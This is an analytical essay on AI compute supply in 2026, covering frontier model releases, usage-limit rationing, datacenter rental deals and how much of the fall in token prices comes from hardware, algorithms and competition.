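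In spring 2026, Nesov thought OpenAI might have a model the size of Anthropic's Mythos by the end of the year, and might sell it at about $10 and $50 once enough GB300 racks were running. He also expected Anthropic to cut Mythos's prices from $25 and $125 to $10 and $50 by then. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5 at those prices in June, and OpenAI matched them with Astra in September.

These forecasts are impressive, but competition explains the matching prices more easily than construction does. Anthropic relied heavily on Google's and Amazon's chips and OpenAI on Nvidia's, and their buildouts followed different schedules. Yet both companies charged $10 and $50, and later $8 and $40.

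### Grok 5 had the racks and still didn't appear

Nesov thought xAI might be in a better position than OpenAI because it had fewer users. With a modest number of racks, it could serve all of them a much larger model at a reasonable speed and price from early 2026.

Elon Musk told investors in November 2025 that such a model, Grok 5, would launch in early 2026 with 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 and Grok 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. At four bits each, the parameters take up 3 terabytes, less than a quarter of one GB200 rack's memory. Colossus 2 had about 1,500 of these racks in October 2025.

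*Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Grok 5 had still not come out in early December 2026. Musk said in April that Colossus 2 was training seven models, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, but didn't say which would become Grok 5. In November he said Grok 5 might need another two or three months. His engineers had meanwhile spent six to eight months rewriting the software for training, reinforcement learning and inference.

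The models the company did serve were much smaller. IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) reports that Grok was running on a model with 0.5 trillion parameters on the social network X in June. In July the company, by then called SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5, which has 1.5 trillion parameters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Musk describing it as comparable to Opus, but faster and cheaper.

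This result makes it easier to tell the explanations apart than OpenAI's releases do. The missing flagship could be due to trouble with training or software rather than a shortage of racks, which is ruled out because SpaceXAI had so much hardware that it rented some to a competitor. Epoch AI reported in May that Anthropic had taken all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, and 新智元 puts the agreement at about 325,000 Nvidia chips.

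Nesov assumed that xAI would have a trained model by January 2026, but it evidently did not have one ready for release. His reasoning still holds in a weaker form, since having enough suitable racks may be necessary for a very large flagship, but it clearly isn't sufficient. Release forecasts based on construction dates also have to account for the chance that the model itself will be late.

### Did Google and Anthropic reach tens of trillions of parameters?

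Google announced the general availability of its Ironwood TPUs on November 6, 2025. Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2025) noted in *Announcing Ironwood TPUs General Availability and new Axion VMs* that Gemini and Claude both train and run on TPUs. Nesov expected flagship models with tens of trillions of parameters to follow around the end of 2026, and named Gemini 4 and Opus 5 as candidates.

The release of Gemini 4 matches the date Nesov predicted. Pichai said in July that the next generation needed much larger base models and that Google was training Gemini 4, and by late 2026 Google Cloud was selling a version called Argon. But Nesov has since guessed that Argon is no bigger than Anthropic's Opus models, with several trillion parameters. If so, his prediction about size was wrong for Google, the company that designs the chips.

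Training may again have been Google's problem, since the model was unfinished eight months after Ironwood went on sale. Its researchers also had less hardware than you would expect from Google's size. About half of the company's AI computing capacity goes to its cloud business, and recommendation systems and other products use some of the rest. Epoch AI couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had more computing capacity than OpenAI at the end of 2025.

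Anthropic gave its very large model a different name. Nesov thinks Opus 5, on sale by August, was probably still small enough for Amazon's Trainium 2 systems. The larger models were Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which have the same specifications. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 and Astra both have 10 to 20 trillion parameters, which would be at the bottom of his predicted range and several months earlier than he predicted. *Behold Mythos!* lists Fable 5's parameter count as undisclosed.

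Even if he is right, Fable 5 isn't quite the flagship he predicted, because Anthropic still recommends an Opus model for everyday work.

### What Fable 5's launch terms reveal

Anthropic's explanation is the best direct evidence that capacity delayed access. The Decoder reports that Anthropic planned to end the separate usage credits for Fable 5 and return the model to regular subscriptions once it had enough capacity. Anthropic had finished the model and decided to sell it to the public, but didn't think it could serve all its subscribers.

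A safety decision doesn't explain those terms. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to vetted organisations, but anyone with an account could buy Fable 5 by the token. Competition doesn't explain the terms well either, because a company under pressure from rivals would want its best model in as many subscriptions as possible.

However, Anthropic could have been short of every type of machine, not only systems with enough memory for a very large model. Its annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, faster than datacenter planners were likely to have anticipated. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of AI chips rose by about 30 percent during the year. The rental of Colossus 1 also suggests that Anthropic wanted whatever machines it could get.

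Nesov argued that Mythos, if it was as large as he thought, would run efficiently only on Google's Ironwood chips, and might cost at least twice as much to serve on other hardware. A reader replied that Anthropic also offered Mythos Preview through Amazon and Microsoft, whose clouds don't use Google's chips. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that Fable 5 was also available on the Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds at launch. Unless Anthropic accepted thin margins or sold only small volumes on Amazon's and Microsoft's machines, the model depended less on one type of chip than Nesov supposed.

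By November, Anthropic listed Fable 5.2 as available on all its paid plans. More racks could explain the wider access, but so could software that kept more of each conversation in memory, leaving the existing racks with less to compute.

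## Who gets access while capacity is short?

Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 on every paid plan, but some plans include none of it in the subscription price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* gives these terms for late 2026:

| Customer | Access to Fable models |
|---|---|
| Free plan | None |
| Pro plan, standard Team and Enterprise seats | Only with usage credits, which cost extra |
| Max and Ultra plans, premium seats | Included, for up to half of the weekly usage limit |
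| Developers and usage-based Enterprise customers | Charged per token at list price |

Max and Ultra subscribers also use up their weekly limit faster with Fable than with other models. Pro subscribers pay for each use of Fable, much as software companies do, except during temporary launch offers.

### Is demand growing faster than supply?

In May 2026, Epoch AI compared its estimate of serving capacity with three rough measures of demand. Two of those measures had been growing about tenfold a year, while capacity was growing 3.4-fold.

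Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second across all its products. That figure probably includes input, so Epoch AI assumes eight input tokens for each output token and estimates about 130 million output tokens per second. Much of this traffic is search summaries, which don't need a frontier model.

The newsletter Exponential View estimates that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion per second. Google accounts for about 25% of that, so the two growth rates are not fully independent. Neither total shows how many tokens came from large models.

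The third measure starts with software engineers, who are among the heaviest users. Apple reportedly lets some of its engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. With typical input included, that buys about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which works out to roughly 1 million output tokens per person per day. There are about 30 million software engineers in the world, and 47 percent of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. If that share of all engineers used tokens at Meta's rate or up to Apple's limit, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. But Apple's figure is a spending cap, not actual use, and few employers are likely to allow that much. This measure also has no growth rate.

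Another problem with the tenfold figure is that Google and Exponential View count tokens companies actually served, which can't exceed what their hardware allows. If tokens grew tenfold while capacity for a fixed model grew 3.4-fold, either a lot of hardware had been idle or a growing share of the tokens came from smaller, more efficient models. Epoch AI leans towards the second explanation. Nobody can observe how many tokens people would have bought from a large model at an unchanged price.

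The estimates are too imprecise to predict when a shortage would begin. With 25,000 input tokens per request, the fleet in Epoch AI's analysis could produce 6 billion output tokens per second. At the two growth rates, demand from engineers would exceed that supply in under five months if it started at 4 billion tokens per second, but in about three years if it started at 200 million.

Company statements are better evidence that capacity was already short. Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth, but its usage grew at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter of 2026, according to AllMind AI's *Anthropic Chief Admits Explosive Q1 Growth Nearly Broke Computing Capacity*. Usage therefore tripled in three months, while a large datacenter takes a year or more to build. *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here* reports that Amazon blamed "capacity constraints" for limiting its growth.

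### How companies ration

Most internet services can charge a flat monthly fee because a heavy user costs little more to serve than a light one. But an AI subscriber who uses the service ten times as much costs roughly ten times as much to serve. Lennart Heim, a co-founder of Epoch AI, made this point in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. He thought companies preferred usage limits to higher prices because limits give everybody some access, though he expected prices to rise eventually.

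Anthropic tried several kinds of rationing in early 2026. In late March, it told subscribers that they would use up their limits faster at peak hours, and some heavy users reported reaching a five-hour limit in 20 minutes. The same racks can serve more people if some users work at other times. Shorter reasoning also helps because it uses fewer output tokens per answer, and several weeks earlier Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had said that the default setting for how much the model thinks was now lower.

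Anthropic also stopped OpenClaw, an agent program, and some other outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. An agent can run around the clock, so it can use far more computing power than the typical subscriber. A less visible way to save capacity is to give people a smaller model unless they ask for a larger one. Anthropic started using Sonnet as a default, and ChatGPT's Auto mode chooses a model for each question, so simple questions need not go to the most expensive one.

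OpenAI made a bigger cut when it began closing Sora, its video generator. At the time, four million developers a week were using Codex, its coding assistant. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has said that the company passes up some opportunities because it lacks computing power, but it may have decided to close Sora because the product earned too little. Peak-hour limits are stronger evidence of a shortage, because a company has little reason to impose them unless its machines are fully used at those hours.

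Epoch AI predicted that a shortage would raise the price of tokens from large models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. So far, the list prices of the strongest models have fallen instead, but some subscribers have had to start paying more for the same model. The Decoder reports that Pro subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly limit on Fable 5 until July 19, 2026. After that, they got a single $100 credit and then had to pay the same rates as developers.

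### Do limits loosen when capacity arrives?

On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's older datacenter in Memphis. According to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, the deal would provide more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month. On the same day, the company raised usage limits, though not for users on the free plan. It doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits, stopped reducing limits at peak hours for Pro and Max subscribers, and let developers send more requests to its Opus models. Developers in the lowest tier could now send 16 times as many input tokens per minute and receive 10 times as many output tokens, according to 9to5Google.

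A week later, Anthropic raised weekly limits by 50 percent, as VibecodedThis (2026) reports in *Claude Code Weekly Limits Are Up 50%, Backed by SpaceX Compute*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said on stage that the SpaceX deal was meant to raise limits for Pro and Max subscribers, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026).

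Anthropic gave the new capacity as its reason for loosening the limits, which is the most direct evidence that a hardware shortage was holding back access. The limits changed before most of the machines could have been in use. IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) reports that Anthropic paid a reduced rate in May and June while the capacity was ramping up. A company that knows when machines will arrive can loosen its limits a little early.

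The new capacity was also fairly small, at 300 megawatts, or about a fifth of what OpenAI's memo said Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Anthropic could still double the five-hour limits because those limits cap bursts of use, and many subscribers presumably never reach them.

However, Anthropic gained Colossus 1's capacity because SpaceX gave it up, not because the datacenter was new. Epoch AI's records list Colossus 1 at about 280,000 H100-equivalents in both November 2025 and May 2026.

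*SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled to connect the site to its other datacenters. *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (凤凰网, 2026) adds, from the same report, that SpaceX had planned to train its best models on three sites at once, but Colossus 1 was more than 16 kilometres from the other two and had an ageing network and a mixture of old and new chips. Machines in a training run have to stay synchronized, so the slowest ones delay the rest. Serving is less affected by these problems, because each server or rack can run its own copy of a model.

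The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* quotes an announcement that lists H100, H200 and GB200 chips at Colossus 1. Nesov estimates that the H100 and H200 servers can comfortably run models of only about a trillion parameters. They could still help Anthropic's customers by running its smaller models, which would free better machines for Opus. Old hardware can therefore ease a general shortage even if it can't make a giant model cheap.

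### Newly built capacity at Colossus 2 and New Carlisle

Colossus 2 is a better test of the effect of construction because it was growing at the time. Epoch AI estimates that its capacity doubled from 556,000 to 1,112,000 H100-equivalents between early April and mid-June 2026, and lists Anthropic as a user from June. Anthropic didn't announce any increase in limits as a result of that growth, but it became more generous with Fable 5 over the following weeks.

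When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, it said it would keep the model in subscriptions beyond June 22 if capacity allowed, but it then had to suspend the model. Fable 5 returned on July 1, and subscribers could use it for up to half of their usage limit (Montti, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*). Anthropic planned to remove it from subscriptions on July 7, postponed that to July 19, and then kept it permanently in the Max and premium Team plans.

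Android Authority attributes these steps to added capacity. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, gives more weight to competition. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol, which performed about as well as Fable 5, and Willison thought few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without Anthropic's best model. Anthropic may have kept Fable 5 in its plans because of competition and been able to do so because of Colossus 2. Willison also wondered whether Anthropic would have to cut back on training to serve the extra users. Shifting capacity in this way would improve access without any construction.

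At other times, limits tightened even though capacity had grown. New Carlisle expanded from about 470,000 to 690,000 H100-equivalents around March 23, 2026, and Anthropic reduced peak-hour limits at about the same time. The added capacity was nearly four fifths that of Colossus 1, but usage had tripled that quarter, and Anthropic may have needed the new chips for training.

The temporary increase in weekly limits also ended, after running for four months and through four announced end dates (paddo, 2026, *The Raise That Is a Cut*). On September 14, Anthropic replaced it with a permanent increase of 25 percent over the original limit. A subscriber whose allowance had gone from 100 to 150 in May now had 125, 17 percent less than in the summer. By then, Colossus 2 had twice its April capacity. A new site's opening date alone is a poor guide to whether limits will loosen, because that depends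 on how fast demand has grown and how much of the site the company uses for serving.

### The price of capacity at short notice

Most of the capacity Anthropic had ordered was still under construction in May 2026. Amazon was to supply nearly one gigawatt of new capacity by the end of the year, and delivery under a five-gigawatt agreement with Google and Broadcom was to begin in 2027. Until then, Anthropic had to rent spare capacity from others.

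An analyst told Fortune (2026) that renting out Colossus 1 might bring SpaceX $3 billion to $4 billion a year, or $1.60 to $2.10 per chip-hour. But Anthropic agreed to pay $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. If the contract covers 325,000 chips, that is about $5.30 per chip-hour, more than twice the estimated $2.18 cost of owning and running a GB200 chip.

Short rentals have been even more expensive. *The AI Bullwhip* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that the price of an H100 rented on demand rose above $9 an hour in early 2023, after ChatGPT's launch. The price must have fallen a long way afterwards, because chip rental prices rose 30 percent during 2026 and that still left contracts like Anthropic's at around $5 an hour.

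Anthropic's dependence on rented machines has grown since May. It now has two agreements with SpaceX, which will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in one quarter on short-term computing, which it buys when demand exceeds its long-term capacity.

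Either side can give 90 days' notice of termination on the first agreement from January 2027 and on the second from March. Musk has said that SpaceX may need the machines back if computing capacity becomes very scarce. Anthropic could therefore lose the capacity under the first agreement in April, before some of the replacements are ready. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes an analyst who warns that contracted capacity may still lack permits and power, and that delays could force Anthropic to limit usage again.

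### Why some developers have servers to spare

In December 2026, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who arrange chip rentals as saying that some AI startups had committed to more servers than they needed. A month earlier, The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* had reported that startups that lease computing from cloud companies and resell it were finding it harder to get enough for their customers, and that some had started to buy chips.

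Both reports can be true because developers commit to capacity long before they know how many customers they will have. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that a company loses its margin if it buys too much and loses customers to rivals if it buys too little. When demand differs from expectations, one company is left paying for idle machines while another turns users away.

The spare machines may also not suit the company that needs them. A reseller may want modern racks for a few months, while a startup may have older servers with two years left on the lease. On a much larger scale, SpaceX's Colossus 1 was poorly suited to training Grok but worked well for Anthropic to serve its customers.

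The brokers' impressions are weak evidence of a general glut because they concern only some startups. A widespread surplus should show up first in lower rental prices, but Epoch AI found that they rose during 2026. A glut could still come later. Tunguz notes that suppliers of transformers, turbines and memory chips have responded to the shortage by building factories that will open in 2027 and 2028, when demand may have slowed.

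### Models that companies hold back for safety

Comparing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's two versions of the same model, helps separate limits on access due to caution from those due to scarcity. Both versions have the same price and need practically the same hardware per token, so a shortage of chips can't explain why only approved organisations could use Mythos.

Anthropic uses separate AI systems, called classifiers, to decide which requests Fable passes to a weaker model. They flag risky questions about science and cybersecurity, as well as distillation, in which a rival uses a model's answers to train its own. Anthropic said the classifiers redirected requests in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, and that it had made them stricter than it would like so that it could release Fable sooner.

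The form of a restriction can therefore show whether it comes from a hardware shortage or a safety concern. When hardware is short, access depends on how much people use a model, when they use it and what they pay. Safety restrictions depend on who the users are and what they ask, and paying more doesn't remove them.

Safety concerns and hardware shortages can delay the same model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the first model of this class, Mythos Preview, only to a small group of security organisations. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company thought at the time that no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release, but it released Fable less than three months later. Anthropic was also very short of hardware that April. Even if the classifiers had been ready, it might have had to wait for capacity or charge a price few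 could pay.

Anthropic has since gained a great deal of capacity but has kept the split. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 went on general sale in September while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners, and Anthropic did the same with version 5.2 in November.

Governments can also interrupt access. Noqta (2026) attributes Fable 5's suspension in June to export controls and says it lasted three weeks. Neither a chip shortage nor Anthropic's own caution caused the suspension.

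The strongest models may not reach the public in any version. Axios reported on November 24, 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than those they sold, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

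A model kept for internal use still needs hardware, so it can worsen access to public models. New datacenters would ease the competition for hardware, but companies would still have to decide that their internal models were safe before releasing them.

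## How fast have prices fallen, and how much of the fall is owed to new hardware?

The price of a fixed level of capability has kept falling since the summer of 2025, probably by a factor of five to ten a year. The price of OpenAI's strongest model fell from $30 per million input tokens in March 2023 to $1.25 in August 2025, but then rose to $10 in September 2026. Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of the fall, and the arrival of better hardware may have helped cause the rise.

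### The price of a fixed level of capability

The best-known estimate dates from early 2025, when Epoch AI compared models on six benchmarks, including MMLU (general knowledge), GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) and HumanEval (coding). For each record score on a benchmark, Epoch AI found the cheapest model that had reached that score at each later date. It then fitted a line to the logarithm of those prices over time and used the slope to calculate the yearly rate of decline. Each price is a weighted average that counts the input price three times and the output price once, so GPT-4's $30 for input and $60 for output become $37.50.

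Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and threshold, with a median of 50. The annual rates in this table follow from Epoch AI's fitted lines.

| Ability matched | Benchmark | Original price | Cheapest later price | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | HumanEval | $3.25, June 2023 | $0.12, December 2024 | 9-fold |
| GPT-3.5 | MMLU | $20.00, November 2022 | $0.07, October 2024 | 16-fold |
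| GPT-4 | MMLU | $37.50, March 2023 | $0.18, February 2025 | 16-fold |
| GPT-4 | GPQA Diamond | $37.50, March 2023 | $0.12, December 2024 | 40-fold |
| GPT-4o | GPQA Diamond | $7.50, May 2024 | $0.12, December 2024 | 900-fold |

The 900-fold rate comes from only four prices over seven months, during which the price fell 62-fold. The fastest declines all began after January 2024, and Epoch AI doubted they would last. Its method also leaves out reasoning models, which write far more tokens per answer, and it can count models that were tuned to a benchmark but lack the underlying skill.

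Gundlach and colleagues, whose measure of cost does count reasoning tokens, found much slower declines between April 2024 and November 2025. For each benchmark they fitted this equation:

log(benchmark cost) = a + b × performance + c × time

Performance here is the log-odds of the score, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), and c gives the yearly change in cost when performance stays the same. The main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

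The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90 percent interval, 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold a year on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems (5.3 to 25.9). The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs, was 4.7-fold a year, but it rests on 13 data points and its interval includes the possibility that the cost did not fall.

New abilities also got cheaper faster than old ones. The cost fell 31-fold a year within the highest range of GPQA scores, compared with 1.7-fold within the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of stronger models made more use of distillation and mixture-of-experts models.

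More recently, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) estimated that a task on the small model GPT-5.6 Luna costs about 6 cents for every dollar it cost on comparable frontier models a year earlier, a 17-fold fall. But OpenAI sells the model, and the estimate depends on an 80 percent price cut that took effect the day the figure was published. At Luna's launch price three weeks before, the task would have cost about 30 cents on the same comparison, a 3.3-fold fall.

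The price of the current model in a given class falls more slowly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models (a 1.9-fold fall per year) and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones (a 1.6-fold fall per year).

### The price of the strongest model on sale

The next table shows OpenAI's list prices per million tokens. The GPT-4 price comes from *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*, the prices for GPT-4o through GPT-5.4 come from UsagePricing (2026), and the last two come from OpenAI. The average uses Epoch AI's three-to-one weighting.

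| Model | Date | Input | Output | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $30.00 | $60.00 | $37.50 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | $2.50 | $10.00 | $4.38 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | $1.25 | $10.00 | $3.44 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | $1.75 | $14.00 | $4.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | $2.50 | $15.00 | $5.63 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | $5.00 | $30.00 | $11.25 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $20.00 |
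| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $8.00 | $40.00 | $16.00 |

The average price fell 11-fold in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or 2.7-fold a year. It then rose almost sixfold in 13 months, but GPT-6.2 Astra still costs less than half of what GPT-4 did at launch.

Anthropic's most capable models started higher but have become cheaper. Mythos Preview cost $25 and $125 in April 2026, Fable 5 cost $10 and $50 in June, and Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40. Google Cloud charged $2 and $10 for Gemini 4 Argon until November 30, 2026, and has charged $4 and $20 since. Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026) calls Argon Google's flagship, so Google's flagship costs half as much as its two rivals' strongest models.

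Part of OpenAI's increase comes from a new top price tier. In its business price list, OpenAI lists Sol as GPT-6, at $2 and $10, and Astra as GPT-6 Pro, which makes Sol the better candidate for its flagship. GPT-6.2 Sol averages $4.00, not far above GPT-5.

Hardware may help explain why the price first rose. If Nesov is right that OpenAI kept GPT-5 small because it had too few racks, the low price of 2025 resulted from the hardware shortage. Once the racks arrived, OpenAI could sell a model that cost more to run, and the price of its best model went up.

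Agents mostly use cached input, so list prices for new input and output also don't show a large saving for them. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20 percent less than GPT-6 Astra for new input, but 60 percent less for cached input, at $0.40 per million tokens instead of $1. The long coding request in SemiAnalysis' example drops from 27 cents to 12, excluding the fee for storing the cache.

### The price cuts of summer 2026

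Sellers of closed models used to keep a model's price unchanged until they replaced the model. Gundlach and colleagues found only one exception in their data. But in the summer of 2026, OpenAI changed the prices of three models within two months of launching them.

VentureBeat's *AI price wars* describes the releases and price cuts in July. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 at the price of Opus 4.8, which was half that of Fable 5, according to Finout. Google introduced two cheap models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. A few days later, on July 30, OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80 percent, from $1 and $6 to $0.20 and $1.20, and that of the mid-range Terra by 20 percent, to $2 and $12.

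On August 21, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship at the time, from $5 for input and $30 for output to $4 and $20, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). A month later, it released GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10 and GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50, which Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026) describes as half the price of the models they replaced. In under three months, Sol-class prices had fallen by a factor of 2.5 for input and 3 for output.

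OpenAI attributed the July cuts to efficiency. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) adds that cheap Chinese open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download and run) had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut* makes the same connection in its headline. Luna's price fell from $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 sold for $4 in May, so Luna went from costing more than Kimi to costing less than a third as much.

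Several of the discounts had end dates, which suggests they were commercial decisions rather than the result of permanently lower costs. The promotional price of GPT-5.6 Sol was due to end on November 30. Google's launch discount on Gemini 4 Argon, a 50 percent credit, lapsed on December 1. A similar discount cuts the price of Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash to $0.75 for input and $3.75 for output until the end of 2026, when prices return to $1.50 and $7.50. Without the discount, these models are cheaper than Gemini 3.5 Flash only for output, which cost $9 on the older model.

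Hardware can't explain a price cut three weeks after launch, because OpenAI could not have replaced many of its chips in that time. Chip rental prices were also rising in 2026. Construction may have affected the September prices more, since the fifth and sixth buildings at Abilene were opening that month and OpenAI had more capacity to fill.

### How much of the fall comes from hardware?

Gundlach and colleagues split the decline into hardware, algorithmic progress and competition, three factors that multiply together. They take the hardware factor from an earlier Epoch AI estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30 percent a year, which means a dollar buys 1.43 times as much computing each year. To remove the effect of profit margins, they look at open-weight models alone. Many companies can sell access to the same open model, so competition should keep its price near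 cost. They attribute the rest of the decline in open-weight prices to algorithmic progress, and any extra decline in the full sample to competition.

| Annual factor | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithmic progress | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total fall in cost | 5.3 | 11.7 |

Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the fall in price is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total. Hardware accounts for 21 percent of the fall on GPQA Diamond and 15 percent on AIME. Algorithmic progress accounts for 70 percent on GPQA Diamond and 48 percent on AIME.

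A simpler calculation leads to the same conclusion. By Epoch AI's newer figure, hardware performance per dollar improves 49 percent a year. At that rate, hardware alone would take almost six years to cut prices tenfold. If prices fall tenfold in one year, other causes must account for a factor of 6.7. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell 312-fold in 21 months, while hardware improving at 49 percent a year would have cut it only twofold, which leaves a factor of about 155 to other causes.

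The 49 percent figure probably understates how much new racks help very large models, because it measures arithmetic per dollar. If a company got both the full 4.4-fold gain from racks in the DeepSeek R1 test and the GB300's full 2.3-fold gain in performance per dollar, its serving costs would fall about tenfold. That estimate is optimistic, and the gain would come only once, over a hardware generation of about two years, which works out to roughly threefold a year. At that rate, hardware could matter as much as algorithms for a model too big for small servers, but it would not be enough to make prices fall tenfold every year.

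Gundlach and colleagues' data would include little of this effect, since few GB200 racks were running before late 2025. If the racks did lower open-weight prices, that gain would have been counted in the algorithmic factor, which is what remains after dividing by arithmetic per dollar.

The algorithmic factor is uncertain for other reasons too. Its 90 percent interval on GPQA Diamond runs from 1.5 to 6.8, and at the low end, algorithms would contribute barely more than hardware. The estimate of about three also covers only the models with the best combination of price and score. Across all open-weight models, the cost of a given GPQA score fell 1.2-fold a year, less than the gain from hardware alone. Researchers still rely on the main estimate because they have no better one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) gives it half the weight in its measure of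 efficiency progress.

The same work cites evidence that the gains from better algorithms are hard to separate from the gains from bigger clusters. Of a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and all other changes contributed a factor of 2.6. The scale-dependent changes save a lot of compute in large models but little in small ones, so developers needed the larger clusters to benefit from them.

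### Smaller models and better serving software

"Algorithmic progress" covers two ways of saving money. Developers can train a smaller model to do what a larger one did, or run the same model more efficiently.

The steepest price drops in Epoch AI's data come from small models. Phi 4, which matched GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond at $0.12, has only 14 billion parameters, so each token requires little arithmetic or memory traffic.

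For the second kind of saving, OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to work on the software that serves its models:

- Sol rewrote production kernels, the programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on the chip. Together with other work on kernels, this reduced the cost of serving by 20 percent.
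- It ran hundreds of experiments on the small draft model used in speculative decoding, then launched and monitored the training of an improved version. Token generation became more than 15 percent more efficient.
- It analysed live traffic to find chips that sat idle while others were overloaded. OpenAI says that better load balancing reduced costs dramatically but gives no figure.
- It tuned settings such as batch size separately for different kinds of request, which had previously involved too many combinations for engineers to test.

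If the two measured gains apply in full, the cost of a token falls by about 30 percent (0.8 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.70). That is enough to cover Terra's 20 percent price cut but not Luna's 80 percent cut, which leaves a factor of 3.5 unexplained. Load balancing may have contributed, but Luna probably also had a comfortable margin at its launch price, or has a thin one now.

A 30 percent saving also lets the same machines produce 44 percent more tokens. If half of OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 served customers, the extra output is equivalent to that of about 0.4 gigawatts of added capacity, or three buildings the size of those at Abilene. OpenAI's engineers likewise describe their work as a response to demand that was growing faster than capacity.

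Outsiders can't measure margins directly. Gundlach and colleagues saw the clearest sign of competition among models scoring 40 to 60 percent on GPQA Diamond, where the price of closed models dropped suddenly and that of open models did not. Epoch AI looked for evidence that shrinking margins had driven the earlier price declines and found none that was clear. The competition factor in the table is the difference between two uncertain estimates, so the 1.2 for GPQA Diamond could easily reflect no effect. The evidence for shrinking margins is stronger in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's price cuts were much larger than the savings it has documented.

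### Open-weight models and home computers

Open-weight models limit how long a seller can keep a high margin on any given ability. In mid-2026, the best of them were about four months behind the best closed models by Epoch AI's measure. The gap in cybersecurity skills was six to seven months.

Epoch AI's price data contain earlier examples. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scored 57 percent on GPQA Diamond, one point more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored in June. DeepSeek-V3 cost $0.48 per million tokens, compared with $6.00 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4 Turbo on MMLU eight months after GPT-4 Turbo's release, at less than a quarter of the price. Gundlach and colleagues found that by November 2025 open-weight models made up most of the best-value models at low and medium cost, while closed models had the highest scores.

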